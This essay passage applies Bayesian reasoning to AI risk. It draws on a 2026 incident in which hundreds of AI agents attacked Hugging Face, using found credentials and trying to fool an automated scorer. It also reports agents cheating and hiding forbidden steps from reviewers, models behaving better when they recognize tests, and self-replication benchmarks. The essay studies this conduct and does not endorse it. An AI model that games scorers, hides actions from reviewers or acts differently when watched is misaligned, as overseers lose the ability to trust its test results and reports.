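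The main reason for caution is that the researchers chose flaws that already had public tests. They also did most of the work on small models that take half an hour to train. They warn that harder flaws may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Repairs might then fall behind improvements in ability. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, while a version on Anthropic's alignment blog is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is a better guide to how much the result should change Ann's and Bob's estimates.

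Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody tested whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. This matters after the Hugging Face incident because the main model's misbehavior grew during training meant to make it better at its work. A repair that the next round of training undoes would be weak evidence of safety.

The agents doing the repairs also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid forbidden steps from the reviewer. That rate is low enough for the research to be useful, and in this case the researchers had fixed tests to judge the results by. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research could be dangerous where success is hard to judge, because a flawed result might fool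 the people checking it.

### Why good behavior becomes weaker evidence

In the earlier example of a demanding test, a safe system passes 95% of the time, and so does a dangerous one that recognizes the test. A dangerous one that doesn't recognize it passes only 30% of the time. If a dangerous system recognizes the test with probability r, then

likelihood ratio of a pass = (0.95r + 0.30(1 − r)) / 0.95

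As r approaches 1, so does the ratio:

| Chance that a dangerous system recognizes the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Independent passes needed to halve the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 14 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.993 | 1.1 | 101 |

Failures become less informative too. If dangerous systems nearly always recognize the test, most failures come from ordinary mistakes that safe systems also make.

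Safety tests are already harder to interpret because AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained two models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from their users. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them, and further experiments showed that they misbehaved less when they thought so. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

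The agents that attacked Hugging Face read the paper describing their test, formed a theory about how the scorer worked and tried to create records that would pass. Their theory was wrong, and they didn't disguise their written reasoning, so investigators could see what they were doing. A system with a better theory might have left less evidence.

Recognizing a test is another ability we would expect in both worlds, so it doesn't show that a system is dangerous. But it makes passing the test less informative. It can also make the risk ratings that companies publish in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models, less informative. If a "low risk" rating rests mainly on good behavior in tests, it can't provide much more evidence than those tests do.

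### Fourteen independent observations

Someone who wanted to put these pieces of evidence together might assign the following probabilities, which are only illustrative:

| Observation | Probability in the dangerous world | Probability in the safe world | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can plan and carry out a large attack | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Agents knowingly break limits to improve their scores | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
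| A company misses several warnings, then discloses the failure | 70% | 60% | 1.17 |
| Other agents can repair well-understood flaws | 75% | 90% | 0.83 |

If the observations were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 1.54. Ann's credence in the dangerous world would rise from 25% to 34%, and Bob's from 0.15% to 0.23%. So a year of dramatic news can leave both close to their starting credences even if neither is stubborn.

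How much evidence of this strength would Bob need before he was as worried as Ann was at the start? His odds would have to rise by a factor of 222. If every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the number required is

ln 222 / ln 1.5 ≈ 13.3

so he would need 14 observations. Thirteen would take him to about 23%, and the fourteenth would take him past 25%, to 30%.

Bob can multiply the ratios only if the observations are independent, and related incidents aren't. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If Bob counted each one as a separate observation with a ratio of 1.5, he would multiply his odds by about 10¹²³ and become almost certain of danger after one week. But nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, and they were taking the same test and encouraging one another.

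Incidents at different times can also share a cause. Suppose they all happen because companies reward models for finishing tasks without checking how they do it. Suppose also that this practice has a 75% chance of being common in the dangerous world and a 50% chance in the safe one, and that it leads to the same number of incidents in both. Then the first incident has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest add no evidence. After 14 incidents, Bob should still be at 0.22%.

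Most real cases fall somewhere in between. For n similar measurements with a correlation of c between each pair, statisticians use this formula for the number of independent measurements they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between observations, 14 of them provide about as much evidence as six independent ones. As a rough guide, that would take Bob to 1.7%. No number of these observations could provide more evidence than ten independent ones, which would take him to about 8%. To go further, he would need evidence of a different kind or from a different source.

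Good news overlaps in the same way. Wen and Kirchner worked on both the repair study and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which found that AI agents outperformed people on another problem in alignment research. The two results support each other, but they come from related methods and some of the same people at the same company, so Ann shouldn't count them as fully independent evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the cruxes it proposed in the 2023 study are probably correlated too, and that it doesn't know how participants would react if several came true together.

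### Whether the 2023 crux has been met

Rosenberg and colleagues summarize the best shared crux in the 2023 study as whether METR or a similar group finds evidence that AI can "autonomously replicate, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown". The investigators' main findings on the Hugging Face incident don't meet this wording, though the incident may look like a clear case.

The agents acquired resources by finding working credentials and using other organizations' computers. But the investigators didn't conclude that the agents could copy themselves and keep running outside OpenAI, and the agents didn't show that they could avoid being shut down. Many of them, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs. When others lost access to Hugging Face, some waited for it to return.

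In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported results from RepliBench, a set of tests that looked directly at whether models can copy themselves. Leading models could do many of the tasks involved, such as renting computers and copying a model's files from a weakly protected system. They struggled with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that models at the time didn't pose a credible threat of copying themselves. That result didn't meet the crux either, but AI has advanced a great deal since then.

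People will probably argue about whether a later result counts as replication. A program that starts a new copy of itself whenever one stops is easy to build. Breaking into guarded computers and secretly running a large model there is much harder, but both could be called replication. If Ann and Bob don't agree on a definition beforehand, each may pick the one that fits their existing view.

It is just as hard to tell whether the events of 2026 have changed prominent people's minds, because few of them publish comparable estimates before and after. A month after the Hugging Face attack, Geoffrey Hinton gave 10 to 20%, the same range he gave on BBC radio in December 2024. He could still have raised his estimate within that range, since a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would take someone from 12% to 17%. Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in September, but one figure doesn't show whether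 the incident raised it. Yann LeCun thinks any figure is a wild guess, so he has no estimate to revise.

### Evidence that would separate the worlds better

Ann and Bob could learn more from the next few years if they wrote down their predictions now. In a small step in this direction, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict what would happen if AI sped up AI research (*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025). To separate the two worlds, each forecaster would need to give two probabilities for every event, one assuming the world is dangerous and one assuming it is safe. Otherwise a correct forecast might show only that the forecaster understands how fast AI is improving.

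Suppose Ann and Bob agree that some event has a 60% chance of happening by 2029 in the dangerous world and a 10% chance in the safe one. If it happens, the odds of the dangerous world go up by a factor of six, and if it doesn't, they go down by a factor of 2.25. In the dangerous world, about seven independent questions this informative would, on average, move Bob to Ann's starting probability. In the safe world, about ten would move Ann to Bob's. Questions this good are hard to find, as the 2023 study showed, but Ann and Bob would learn more from a few of them than from a long series of ambiguous incidents.

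The Hugging Face attack suggests some possible precursors. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, so one precursor could be an agent that hides its actions from people over several weeks when its task gives it no reason to. Another could be a tendency to cheat that returns after researchers remove it and train the model further on ordinary tasks. Ann and Bob would have to agree on details such as how often the behavior must occur, who decides whether it has, and how hard people will look for it, since a precursor that nobody looks for will seem not to have happened.

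Investigators could also ask more informative questions about incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training caused the behavior and whether the planned fixes would address that cause. OpenAI's agreement with the August investigators left these questions out. The answers would be more relevant to Ann and Bob's disagreement than the number of agents involved. Ann should become less worried if the behavior came from a few faulty tasks and disappeared once OpenAI fixed them, and Bob should become more worried if it kept returning in new forms.

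Methods that examine a model's internals as well as its behavior could help most with systems that recognize tests. Written reasoning was very useful in the Hugging Face investigation, but a model may not write down everything that affects what it does. If researchers could find the pattern of activity inside the network that goes with recognizing a test and suppress it, they could see how the model behaves without it. In the example above, if the chance of recognition fell from 90% to zero, halving the odds of danger would take one passed test instead of ten.

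Researchers would first have to measure how often such a method is wrong. One group could give a hidden aim to some models but not others, and a second group could use the method to try to tell which were which. Suppose the method finds 80% of the hidden aims and raises a false alarm for 10% of the ordinary models. If those rates also held for hidden aims that arose by accident, an alarm would multiply the odds that a model had one by eight, and a clean result would divide them by 4.5. But an aim that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would add that a method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. Researchers could partly test this by fixing the method in advance and checking whether its error rates stay the same on each new generation of models.
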